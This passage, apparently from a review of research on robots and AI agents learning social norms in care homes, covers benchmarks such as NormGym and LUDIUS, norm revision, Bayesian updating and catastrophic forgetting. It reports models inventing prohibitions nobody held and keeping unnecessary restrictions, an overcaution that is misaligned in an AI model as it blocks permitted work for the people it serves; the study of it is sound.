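| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

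Four smaller models that anyone can download scored between 0% and 4%. Reinforcement learners trained on each norm separately for a million steps reached at most 12.7% in the café and 2% elsewhere.

The human score of 88% counts only the best result for each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. An average person might score well below 88%, so the table doesn't show how far the models are from ordinary human performance.

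The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show that telling it the norm more than doubled its score, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule rather than from being unable to follow it. This is a reason for care home staff to state their customs whenever they can, since even one sentence from a nurse would probably help more than a better model.

The models also had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.7% on queues and 30.3% on allocation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.8% and 48.5%. Allocation norms are probably the closest to the unwritten customs of a lounge, such as who sits in which armchair.

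### Learning mainly from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked the newcomers' written beliefs, using GPT-5.6 Sol to score them against the true norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps, then levelled off well short of the true norm. These models kept breaking the norm and seeing red crosses, but made little further use of the crosses.

A model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule, and none received a cross. The model kept its belief until it received a cross for one of its own moves. Oldenburg and Tan's learner would have treated each of those 173 moves as evidence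 against the rule. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or about equally on others' experience and their own.

A robot that learns this way has to offend people to improve, which is especially bad in a home for frail people. It will also keep rules that nobody holds. In Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% of the separate rules were additions that the true norm neither contained nor implied, such as areas to keep out of. These invented prohibitions persist because the robot stays out of the area, so nobody tells it that it could have gone in, and it overlooks the people who walk through freely.

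Training on the task helped little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it further on examples from 33 of the norms, then tested it on the other 17. Before this training, it never achieved joint success. The best training method taught it both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves, and raised its joint success rate to 13.7% (7 of 51 visits). Even then, it hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents. The researchers fine-tuned only this model, and larger ones might benefit more.

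NormGym is easier than a real home in some ways, because each norm stayed fixed and every violation drew an immediate, unmistakable sanction. A resident at home may frown minutes later, frown at something else, or keep her annoyance to herself. NormGym is harder in another way, because real customs usually have a purpose that a model could guess. For example, a rule about silence where people nap is much easier to infer than one about even-numbered turns.

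### Telling a norm from a habit

People also do things regularly that no norm requires. For example, a nurse might hum or always take the lift. A robot that learns by watching has to tell these habits apart from customs that people would enforce.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Room*, using conversation instead of movement. A newcomer, run by a small language model, joins two other models to discuss exam questions. The group follows one of 48 hidden rules, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply "No response." and withhold reasoning that would have helped it to answer. This sanction is more realistic than a red cross, since people often go quiet after a breach of manners without saying why.

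Remembering the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomers to follow the group's norm, even with a leading model. They did much better with an extra component dedicated to working out the norm and editing each message to fit it. In one version, this component compared messages the group had accepted with messages it had refused. Results still varied widely with the type of rule and the model.

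Wynn and colleagues then gave the other two agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, and the models that followed the norm best also tended to copy the quirks most. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the model's written version also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Comparing accepted and refused messages reduced the copying but did not end it.

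Copying remained a problem even when it interfered with the task. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as starting each message with a sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet had little room left for the answer or the norm. With the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions, but in studies that Wynn and colleagues cite, they do so less when they lose something by it.

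NormGym reports somewhat more encouraging results. When Li and colleagues had all the scripted agents perform an extra habit that nobody enforced, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six of eight norms. The test was easy, though, because the model had already mastered all eight. On one of the other two, which required agents to avoid the bottom door, the model mistook the other agents' habitual pauses for a rule about queues and right of way.

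The care-home robot can do harm if it copies a habit by mistake. Suppose staff in the east corridor stay silent after lunch, and one nurse also whispers everywhere else. If the robot starts whispering too, residents with poor hearing will miss their reminders. Counting how many different people do something would help here, because one whispering nurse is weak evidence of a custom, but it would not help with a habit that everyone shares. For shared habits, Wynn and colleagues propose asking whether people would still have objected if one part of the behaviour had been missing. Where a mistake would do no harm, the robot could find out by leaving out one copied behaviour at a time and watching whether anybody minds.

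## Noticing that a norm has changed and adopting new procedures

A rule that the robot has learned correctly can still go out of date. Sometimes a person announces the change, as when the care-home manager moves the vacuuming from 15:00 to 10:00 to make room for the singing group. The robot then only has to carry out the change properly, which includes dealing with half-finished jobs and old exceptions. If nobody announces the change, the robot must infer from people's behaviour that something has changed. For instance, the residents who nap beside the east corridor might move to another floor, and the hour of silence after lunch would gradually lapse.

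### Relaxing, strengthening and altering a norm

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, classify revisions by comparing the behaviours that violate the old norm with those that violate the new one. A relaxation permits everything the old norm permitted and more, a strengthening forbids everything the old norm forbade and more, and any other replacement is an alteration. Moving the vacuuming from three to ten is an alteration, because vacuuming only at three no longer complies and vacuuming only at ten now does. Allowing any time between two and five would be a relaxation.

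In their notation, a norm has a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. One of their examples is a road 10 km long with a speed limit of 15 km/h, whose designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. At 15 km/h the journey takes 40 minutes, so drivers who obey the norm defeat its purpose. The designer can relax it in three places:

| Part relaxed | New norm | Time on the road at the limit |
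|---|---|---|
| Condition | The limit applies only in heavy traffic | Still 40 minutes in heavy traffic |
| Prohibition | The limit rises to 20 km/h | 30 minutes |
| Deadline | The limit ends halfway along | 20 minutes for the first half, then up to the driver |

All three changes relax the limit, but applying it only in heavy traffic leaves the problem unsolved whenever the road is busy. Anyone revising a rule therefore has to check the new version against its purpose.

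The analysis is preliminary and includes no experiments, but the categories help staff decide how carefully to announce a change. If the robot misses the announcement of a relaxation, its old behaviour still complies with the new rule. If it misses a strengthening or an alteration, it may break the new rule the next time it acts, so staff should make sure it has received the message. But a missed relaxation can go unnoticed indefinitely, because few people complain about a robot that keeps to an unnecessary restriction.

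Dell'Anna and colleagues treat the sanction separately. Cutting the fine for speeding from €10,000 to €5 would also get more cars through in time, because more drivers would ignore the limit. An engineer could similarly lower the penalty a robot's planner assigns to vacuuming late. But staff who read the unchanged rule would still expect the old behaviour, so it is better to change the rule itself.

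### When the rule changes during a job

Suppose the manager says at 15:10 that from now on the robot must not vacuum the lounge in the afternoon. The robot has already cleaned half the floor and moved a chair out of the way.

In *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Glaze and Inclezan (2025) simulate a mining robot that has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, on a grid of nine squares. In Safe mode it enters only low-risk squares, in Normal mode it also enters medium-risk ones, and in Risky mode it ignores the risk and the required order. The job takes 14 steps in Safe mode, 12 in Normal and 7 in Risky. When a human controller switches the robot from Safe to Normal after three steps and to Risky after seven, it finishes in ten.

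Each time the mode switches, the robot makes a new plan from where it is. It judges its earlier actions by the mode in force when it took them, much as new laws usually do not apply to past conduct. It also treats each ore as a separate subgoal, so it can still complete part of the job if the new mode prevents it from completing all of it.

These choices would suit the care-home robot. It should not record the vacuuming it did before 15:10 as a violation, since a learning program might then learn the wrong lesson from it. A half-cleaned floor also has some value. But the manager has tightened the rules, whereas both switches in the mining example loosened them. If the robot just stopped, it would leave its vacuum and the misplaced chair in people's way. The new plan has to include putting the chair back, which the old plan may have left until the end.

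*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes replanning similarly. The program starts from the interrupted state and considers its current goals along with any new norms. It may already have achieved some of the old goals, and others may no longer matter. How often it should check whether its plan is still viable depends partly on how much computation the check requires. Checking only before a plan starts, as the method in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* does, is enough for a greeting. During a half-hour vacuuming job, the robot should also check between stages.

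### Reviewing old exceptions

A procedure has usually acquired exceptions by the time it changes. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* proves which of a person's earlier statements remain in force after that person makes a later one. In its examples, a woman called Karli gives an assistant instructions about her medical records.

- **A later, broader prohibition cancels an earlier, narrower permission.** Karli says that the assistant must tell her children about her health conditions, and later says not to share her medical records. The assistant may then no longer tell the children.
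- **A narrower prohibition survives a broader permission, whichever came first.** If Karli has said not to tell her husband about her prescriptions, a later statement that the assistant may share her records does not cancel that.

Both results favour the prohibition. This is sensible for medical records, and it would also protect a resident who has asked the robot not to greet her aloud. If the manager later tells the robot to greet everybody, it still does not greet her aloud.

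Letting a ban cancel an existing permission works less well when doing nothing is the more dangerous choice. Suppose a robot has permission to vacuum up broken glass at any time. A manager's ban on afternoon vacuuming would then cancel that permission, although the manager was probably thinking only of the noise. The proofs also concern one speaker's wishes, while a care home's exceptions come from residents, nurses and managers with different authority.

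When the home moves the lounge vacuuming from three to ten, it should review the exceptions to the old procedure, which is much faster if the robot has stored a reason with each one. The robot no longer needs to skip Wednesdays because a physiotherapist uses the lounge at three, but the exception for anyone asleep there still applies. The new time may also need its own exceptions, perhaps for residents who read the newspaper in the lounge in the morning. The robot could show the manager the old list and ask which exceptions to keep, drop or rewrite.

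If the manager withdraws a rule without replacing it, the software needs a default. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* recommends forbidding sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, unless someone has permitted them, and permitting simple acts, such as walking, unless someone has forbidden them. So the robot may still say hello after the manager cancels the greeting rule, but it must stop discussing residents' medicines with their families if he cancels the rule that allows it.

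### LUDIUS and the reversed household rules

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots follow explicitly stated rules. In its benchmark, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, controls a simulated household robot. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes in six editions, each covering one simulated week. Three editions follow different households and test 15 social skills, such as remembering preferences and understanding hints. The other three focus on safety, requests that affect several people, and norms specific to one family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year.

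The model receives the household rules with its instructions every time it makes a decision. To pass, the robot usually has to reach its goal without breaking a rule. In one example, the household allows no sound from its speakers after 10 p.m., and someone asks for the news at 11:10. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound, and it fails if it refuses the request.

| Success rate | All episodes | Family norms | Several people |
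|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 85% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 87% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 82% | 71% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 77% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 78% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 (best open model) | 69.3% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 37% | 13% |

The models did well at changing course mid-action, which the benchmark calls repair. The best models from six developers averaged about 88%. In one example, the robot has just picked up a grapefruit drink when the resident says she doesn't drink it anymore, and it should put the drink back. Her remark also means the robot should not fetch that drink next week, but putting it back is enough to pass.

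The same six models averaged 87.4% on remembering facts about people but only 66.1% on working out what each person knows or believes. So when a procedure changes, a robot may retain Monday's announcement but fail to infer that a resident who was in hospital that day hasn't heard it.

To rule out the possibility that models passed the Seollal episodes because they already knew Korean customs, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that the robot had to serve children before elders, for example. They tested seven models, giving 77 model-episode pairs. Of the 57 pairs that passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, handed an object to an elder with both hands under one rule and with one hand under the other. In the one failure, Gemini 4 Argon searched its memory until it ran out of allowed calls.

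This is good evidence that capable models act on a stated rule even when it contradicts the usual custom. But 56 out of 57 overstates their reliability, because the 57 exclude every pair that failed under the original rules. Of all 77 pairs, 73% passed both versions. GPT-4o contributed only one pair, so the result is almost no evidence about weaker models. Each run also used a single version of the rules, so no robot had to give up a rule it had been following, which a change of procedure requires.

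The benchmark also resets the record before every episode, giving each model a history in which the robot has always behaved correctly. This keeps the scores comparable but prevents a robot's mistakes from affecting the following days.

### Changes that nobody announces

Residents might start using the lounge for quiet reading in the evening without telling the robot, which still speaks aloud there. An objection from one person could mean that the custom has changed, or only that the person is having a bad evening. The robot should neither change its rule at the first objection nor wait until it is certain.

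Bayes' rule can set a pace between these extremes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot starts with a 1% belief that the norm has changed, and that an objection is seven times likelier if it has. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each independent objection multiplies them by seven. After three,

odds = (1 / 99) × 7 × 7 × 7 ≈ 3.5, a probability of 3.5 / 4.5 ≈ 0.78

| Objections | From different people | All from one annoyed person |
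|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | 7% | 7% |
| Two | 33% | 10% |
| Three | 78% | 14% |

The last column is lower because a person who has complained once will probably complain again whatever the custom is. Suppose she does so 90% of the time if the norm has changed and 60% if it has not. Each further complaint then multiplies the odds that the norm has changed by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If she would complain every time in either case, her further complaints leave the belief at 7%. Three complaints from her are still a good reason to be quiet around her, but they are weak evidence about everybody else.

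Evenings without an objection are evidence that the norm has not changed. The factor of seven could come from an objection rate of 35% if the norm has changed and 5% if it has not. An evening when the robot speaks and nobody objects then multiplies the odds of a change by 0.65 / 0.95 ≈ 0.68. Suppose the robot speaks on ten evenings and people object on three of them. If the norm either changed before the first evening or not at all, the belief that it changed rises only to about 20%. But if the objections came on the last three evenings, the norm may have changed after the seventh, and the earlier calm evenings are little evidence against that. A robot that stores only totals cannot distinguish this pattern from objections scattered across the ten evenings, so it should store dates.

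The robot's starting estimate of the probability that a rule has changed should depend on how long ago it last had evidence about the rule. If a norm has a 1% chance of changing each week, the chance that a garden rule has changed during 20 weeks of winter is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In spring, a single objection would raise that to 61%.

### Letting old evidence fade

A simpler way to keep up with change is to give recent evidence more weight. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, do this in a smart-home assistant, a program that controls lights, heaters and other devices but has no body. When a user says something vague, such as "movie night", it looks up to ten similar past commands and gives each a weight:

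w = S³ × e^(−0.1 t)

S measures how similar the old command is to the new one, and t is the old command's age in days. Cubing S gives weak matches little weight: a similarity of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.125. The other factor halves the weight about every seven days. The estimated chance that the user wants a device on is the weighted share of past occasions when it was on.

Suppose the robot in the care-home lounge gets one reaction a day, and people welcome its voice every evening for six months and then begin to object every evening. With a plain count, it would take another six months for the objections to equal the welcomes. With the same fading, the objections would outweigh the older reactions after seven days. If each reaction's weight halved every day instead, one evening's objection would count for as much as the previous six months of welcomes. The rate of fading determines how long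 an exception can last before the robot treats it as a change in the norm.

Reducing the weight of past reactions with each day that passes causes problems after a gap in interaction. Suppose a resident enjoyed the robot's company on ten evenings and then spent a month in hospital. Those ten evenings have a combined weight of about 0.3 when she returns. If she sends the robot away on her first evening back, that one reaction has a weight of 0.9 the next day and outweighs all ten, though she may only have been tired.

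Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, discount by experience instead. In their simulated traffic, each vehicle keeps a value for following a norm and another for violating it, and updates whichever it has just tried:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest reward

If α is 0.1, an experience loses half its influence after about seven further tries, regardless of how many days those take. A norm can strengthen into an obligation or a prohibition and weaken back towards neutral as conditions change. But the vehicles experiment less as a situation becomes familiar, so an experienced vehicle would be slow to discover that breaking an old norm now works better.

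Neither kind of fading should apply to standing instructions such as the medicine reminder, which only the operator can withdraw.

A robot can also delete memories that a new objection contradicts, but this helped only a little in Zhang and colleagues' tests with CRAFT. Deletion is risky because the objection may be temporary, and the robot would then have to relearn the old preference. It is safer to keep the old memory and mark it as replaced. Similarly, the memory system in LUDIUS retrieves ten facts for the robot, five by similarity alone and five with a bonus for recent facts, so new information gets priority without crowding out the old. In a trial on an earlier version of one household, this mix found the needed fact more often than similarity alone.

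Some norms alternate between known versions, and the robot should keep them all. A care home might have one set of rules for ordinary weeks and another for flu outbreaks. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, represent such norms as a set of states with rules for moving between them. They also study whether a newcomer can recognise the norms in force by observation. In some systems the newcomer will eventually succeed whatever it does, while in others it has to choose its actions well. A care-home robot could recognise the current state more easily by looking for a sign of it, such as staff wearing masks.

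Fast adaptation can also make a robot switch back and forth between norms. If one group of residents wants quiet in the lounge and another wants conversation, the robot might change its rule every week. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) lists preventing such oscillation as an open problem and warns that software could change norms faster than people can evaluate the changes. One partial remedy is to require more evidence for reversing a recent change than for making it. In the lounge, a better remedy is to find out that two groups of residents want different things.

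### Temporary deviations and lasting changes in AdaHome

Lim and colleagues tested AdaHome on 30 simulated sequences of eight commands each. In some, the user always wanted the same thing. In others, the user briefly departed from a preference or changed it for good. They compared AdaHome with a system that retrieved past preferences, added them to the language model's prompt, and updated its memory when a preference changed.

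| | AdaHome | Retrieval system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the preference was stable | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Returned to the old preference after a deviation | 80% | 10% |
| Adapted to a lasting change | 100% | 30% |
| Average turns to adapt | 2.6 | 2.0 |

AdaHome took slightly longer on average than the retrieval system (last row) but was right far more often. The retrieval system adapted in only 30% of the sequences with a lasting change, and its average presumably covers only that 30%. Its 10% recovery rate shows the danger of overwriting a memory after one unusual request.

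The samples are small. If the researchers divided the sequences evenly, there were ten of each kind, so 80% recovery means eight sequences and 100% adaptation means ten. The user also approved or corrected the assistant's choices, which is much clearer evidence than a resident's frown. The method handles only on/off choices, so it could learn whether to greet someone but not how loudly.

AdaHome uses a language model to reduce each command to one or two words before storing it, so that "movie night" and "let's watch a film" count as the same request. Without this step, AdaHome adapted to only 70% of lasting changes and took 3.1 turns, but it recovered from 90% of temporary deviations. The step would need care in a robot because shortening a command can remove the reason for an exception. In one test sequence, the user asks for a cosy evening, mentions a headache, and wants the light off just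 this once. If the assistant stores only "cosy", it loses the best clue that the change is temporary.

### Being told and having to notice

A model that is told a new rule can follow it from its first action. In LUDIUS, models that could already do the task did this when the rules were reversed. Stating the norm also helped in NormGym, where it more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success. When nobody states the change, a system makes repeated mistakes before it adapts. AdaHome needed 2.6 turns to adapt even when a user corrected it. After the rule changed in CRAFT, a simulated arm put three bowls on the wrong plate and didn't ask about any of them.

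The tasks differ too much to compare the percentages directly, and each kind of test leaves out a difficulty that deployed robots face. In LUDIUS, the model receives the rule in clear writing from a reliable source, whereas a robot in a noisy lounge might mishear an announcement or accept one from someone without authority over the schedule. The tests of unannounced change use simulated people who give feedback far more dependably than residents do, so a deployed robot would probably adapt more slowly.

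Even so, a robot that suspects a change should ask a member of staff instead of waiting for more objections, because being told has a large enough advantage. Suppose following an outdated rule for another week does 10 times as much harm as taking up a nurse's time with a question. Asking is worthwhile once the chance of a change exceeds 10%. In the lounge example, the robot would ask after the second objection if two different people had complained, and after the third if all the objections came from the same woman. The nurse might answer that the residents now read there in the evening, or that the woman has had a toothache since Tuesday.

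## Learning the norms of new places without forgetting the old

A robot also meets different norms when it moves to a new place. If the care home starts sending its robot to the chapel, the loud hello that people welcome in the lounge is out of place there, even though nobody has changed a rule. If a neural network scores the robot's actions, engineers have to train it on the chapel, and training on new data can damage what the network learned earlier about the lounge. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

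### How a network forgets

A network with only two weights can show the cause. It scores a loud greeting from 1 to 5:

score = a × (people are present) + b × (this is the chapel)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. After training in the lounge, a is 4 and b is 0, so greeting people there scores 4, which is what residents want. The same greeting should score 2 in the chapel, but the network also gives it 4. Ordinary training reduces the error by adjusting every weight that contributed to it. Both weights contributed equally, so both fall by 1, to a = 3 and b = −1. The chapel score is now correct, but the lounge score has dropped to 3.

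Weights of a = 4 and b = −2 would have given both rooms the right score. Training didn't find them because it used no examples from the lounge. Replay solves this by mixing stored examples from earlier rooms into the new training. With one lounge scene included, 4 and −2 are the only weights that fit. Real networks have far more weights, many of which affect the scores in every room, so replay usually reduces forgetting but doesn't fully prevent it.

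### New actions and new places

A robot may have to learn new actions in a familiar place or familiar actions in a new place. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) calls the first task-incremental learning and the second domain-incremental learning. Adding "carry hot soup" to the actions a network can score is task-incremental, because the network needs a new output for the same kinds of scene. Adding the chapel is domain-incremental, because the scenes change but the outputs don't. In the third type, class-incremental learning, the network must also identify the task.

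A method that prevents forgetting in one kind of incremental learning may fail in another. In tests on handwritten digits, *A Methodology-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found that replay did well in all three kinds. Methods that protect important weights from change worked for task-incremental learning, but did poorly at domain-incremental learning on one of the two sets of digits.

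The care-home robot has a map, so its software could give the network the name of the room the robot is in. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) points out that a network which is always given the identity of its task can have separate components for each task. A separate final layer for the chapel would leave the lounge's layer unchanged, but the new layer would have to learn the chapel's scores from scratch. The room's name also doesn't show whether the chapel is being used for a service or a coffee morning.

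### Learning one action after another

*Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020) presents MANNERS-DB, a set of 1,000 computer-generated living-room scenes with human ratings. Each scene shows the robot Pepper, usually with people nearby, and some include children, a pet or music. Fifteen people per scene rated how appropriate 16 actions would be, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Eight of the actions, such as vacuuming or carrying drinks, were in a circle around the robot, and the other eight were in the direction of an arrow.

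Raters found most actions more acceptable when the robot was further from people, especially vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects. The exception was starting a conversation, which they rated highest when the robot was very close. The researchers had expected people to dislike this, but perhaps a robot that close bothers people less in a picture than in person.

Tjomsland and his co-authors then trained a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a mean and a spread. The spread, σ, is large while the weight's value is still uncertain. The mean changes at a rate of

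σ × the general learning rate

so a weight that earlier training has settled hardly moves when the network learns the next action. This protects earlier learning without storing any examples.

In the longer journal version, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) compared this network with an ordinary one. They measured root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and human scores. When the networks learned all 16 actions at once, their errors were similar, at 0.46 for the ordinary network and 0.48 for the Bayesian one. When they learned the actions one at a time, the ordinary network's error rose to 0.97 and the Bayesian network's to 0.63. Part of the increase comes from having only an eighth as many training examples per action, but both networks had the same shortage, so the difference between them suggests that the protection worked.

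Both networks received 29 numbers describing each scene, such as the distance to the nearest person, so neither had to interpret a picture. All the scenes were set in the living room.

### Sharing what robots learn

A robot working alone in one home has few examples to learn from. In federated learning, several robots train on their own data and send their model weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. The images stay on the robots, which helps protect residents' privacy. *Federated Learning of Socially Appropriate Agent Behaviours in Simulated Home Environments* (2024) found that simple averaging worked well on this kind of problem, and that replay helped the robots learn in one context after another.

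Churamani, Checker and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning*, proposed a method called FedLGR that shares less. It divides each robot's network into a "root", which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a "top", which turns the features into scores. When the robot learns something new, the method works as follows:

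1. A generator produces imitation features resembling those from earlier scenes, and the top gives them scores.
2. The top trains on a mixture of the new scenes and these imitations.
3. The root trains only on the new scenes, and slowly, because the imitations stop being useful if the root starts to describe scenes differently.
4. The robots send their roots to the server for averaging, and keep their tops and generators to themselves.

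The researchers divided the MANNERS-DB scenes among either two or ten simulated robots. Each robot learned first from scenes with a circle and then from scenes with an arrow. After the second set, FedLGR had the highest correlation in both setups. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predicted scores rise and fall with the human ones. FedLGR also had the lowest error with ten robots, 0.55. With two robots, its error was 0.68, while a version that replayed stored examples instead of imitations had an error of 0.53, which contradicts Churamani and colleagues' statement that FedLGR did best in every evaluation.

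All the simulated robots were learning the same customs, because their ratings came from one dataset. Real homes differ. Imagine that nine homes rate a greeting after lunch at 4, and a tenth, where residents nap at that hour, rates it at 1. If sharing had the effect of averaging these scores, the result would be

(9 × 4 + 1) / 10 = 3.7

and the tenth robot would greet people who were trying to sleep. Apart from the ethical objection to letting a majority decide, this would be a plain error about what the tenth home wants.

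FedLGR reduces this risk by keeping the tops separate, so the other nine homes cannot directly overwrite the tenth home's low score. They could still weaken the custom through the shared root. For example, closed bedroom doors might be the only visible sign of the rest hour. If closed doors make no difference to the scores in the other nine homes, the averaged root may stop encoding them, and the tenth robot's top would then have no information about whether the doors are closed.

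A better test would give the simulated robots conflicting ratings for similar scenes, then check each robot against the ratings from its own home. Until someone runs that test, a robot in a home with an unusual custom should also store that custom as an explicit rule that sharing cannot change.

### "Mind the Context": six places in turn

In *Mind the Context* (August 2026), Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues studied new places directly. They point out that similar groups of people can call for different behaviour in different places. Starting a conversation may be fine in a crowded living room, but it would disrupt a crowded office meeting.

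The researchers used 2,000 synthetic scenes with the robot Pepper: 1,000 in a home and 200 in each of two large offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office. About three people per scene had rated nine actions from 1 to 5, and the network learned to predict the average rating. The actions were vacuuming, mopping, cleaning, starting a conversation, and carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects or large objects.

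Their system processes people and surroundings separately. Image software first finds the people, robots and pets in the scene, then produces two pictures. One shows only these figures on a blank background. The other shows the room with a box covering each figure, plus ten decoy boxes in positions taken from other scenes of the same place, so that the boxes don't reveal where people are standing. Each picture goes through its own branch of the network, and a final part combines the two results into nine scores.

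The network learned the six places one after another, starting with the home. Its replay store held 60 examples, 5% of the training set, divided about equally among the places it had already learned. Half of each new training mixture came from this store. In the table, forgetting is the average rise in error on earlier places after the network learned later ones.

| | Error | Correlation | Forgetting |
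|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches, replay | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Two branches, no replay | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| One branch, replay | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| One branch, no replay | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Two branches, all places at once | 0.76 | 0.57 | – |
| One branch, all places at once | 0.75 | 0.58 | – |

Replay cut forgetting in the two-branch network by three-quarters and brought its error to within 0.02 of the error of the same network trained on all six places at once. The network forgot little even without replay, so "catastrophic" is too strong a word for this test. Five of the six places were office spaces, so learning one may have done little harm to what the network knew about the others. Moving between a lounge and a chapel might cause more forgetting.

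The evidence for separating people from surroundings is weaker. With replay, the two-branch network's error was 0.01 lower than that of a single branch that processed the whole picture, which is less than the variation between repeated runs on different parts of the data. When the networks trained on all the places at once, the single branch was slightly better. Separation may help a little against forgetting, but the full system needed about 7.5 seconds per picture, nearly all of it to detect the people, while the single branch needed 0.085 seconds. A robot that has to decide whether to greet someone in a corridor would do better with the single branch and a replay store.

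The order in which the network learned the places made little difference. Across five orders, the overall error stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. The error on the home was lowest, at 0.84, when the network learned the home last, compared with 0.88 when it learned the home first.

### Putting an error of 0.78 in perspective

Karpinski and colleagues also tested three small vision-language models without training them on the ratings. The models' scores correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.22 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.05 for DeepSeek-VL-1.3B and −0.16 for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B. The researchers did not test any large model, so the result is only weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

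DeepSeek's scores were nearly unrelated to people's, yet its error was only 0.86. A model can get a fairly low error just by giving every action a middling score. The two-branch network's error, 0.78, was only about 9% lower than DeepSeek's, so its correlation of 0.55 is better evidence than its error that it learned something about which actions suit which scenes.

FedLGR did worst in this comparison, with an error of 2.09 and a correlation of −0.05. A program that answered 3 every time could never have an error above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had adapted FedLGR to the six places themselves. A score this bad suggests that the method did not suit the new set-up or that the adaptation went wrong, so it is not good evidence against sharing between robots.

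### What a small replay store leaves out

By the time the network learns the sixth place, the five earlier ones share 60 stored examples, or 12 each. Those 12 must represent the 600 home scenes it trained on. If someone is asleep in 5% of the scenes from a lounge, there is a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that 12 randomly chosen scenes include no sleeper. Replay could then preserve the ordinary score for vacuuming while the network forgets the exception for sleeping people. Choosing some of the stored scenes because they contain exceptions would be safer.

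Replay can also preserve outdated norms, because a stored scene with its old rating keeps training the network towards the old behaviour. Each scene in these datasets has one fixed set of ratings, so the tests can't show how well a network would adapt when a norm changes. A robot in a home would need to record when each rating was made and replace any that no longer apply.

All the scenes are computer-generated still images, so they leave out anything people said or did earlier. Collecting real scenes would be a lot of work. For each office, the network trained on about 120 scenes, with three raters judging nine actions in each, or roughly 3,200 judgements. Few care homes could ask their staff for that many judgements every time the robot starts work in another room.

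### What an average of three ratings hides

An average can hide a split between people who like an action and people who hate it. With only three raters, the individual scores may not show the split either. If half of all people would rate a greeting 1 and the other half 5, three randomly chosen raters would all give the same score a quarter of the time. With 15 raters, that would happen about once in 16,000 scenes.

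The 2022 version of *Mind Your Manners!* shows how much people disagree. It reports the agreement between single raters on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means that two people rating the same scene are no more alike than people rating different ones. Agreement was 0.34 for mopping around the robot and 0.04 for carrying drinks in the direction of the arrow. If r is this figure, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

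reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three raters, the average scores have a reliability of 0.61 for mopping and 0.11 for drinks. If the people who rated the newer scenes agreed about as much, nearly nine-tenths of the variation in the average scores for drinks would come from who happened to rate each scene. The highest correlation to expect between any network's predictions and such averages is the square root of their reliability, about 0.78 for mopping and 0.33 for drinks. Some of the gap between 0.55 and a perfect correlation may therefore be due to noise in the ratings.

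Predicting where people will disagree is harder still. In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) trained programs to sort scenes into those where raters would agree and those where they would not. The best program scored 56% on an extended version of MANNERS-DB with about three raters per scene, where guessing would score 50%, and the best score was 64% on the original scenes, which had about 15 raters each. Human volunteers did no better than chance on either set. A robot therefore can't rely on such a program to decide when to ask.

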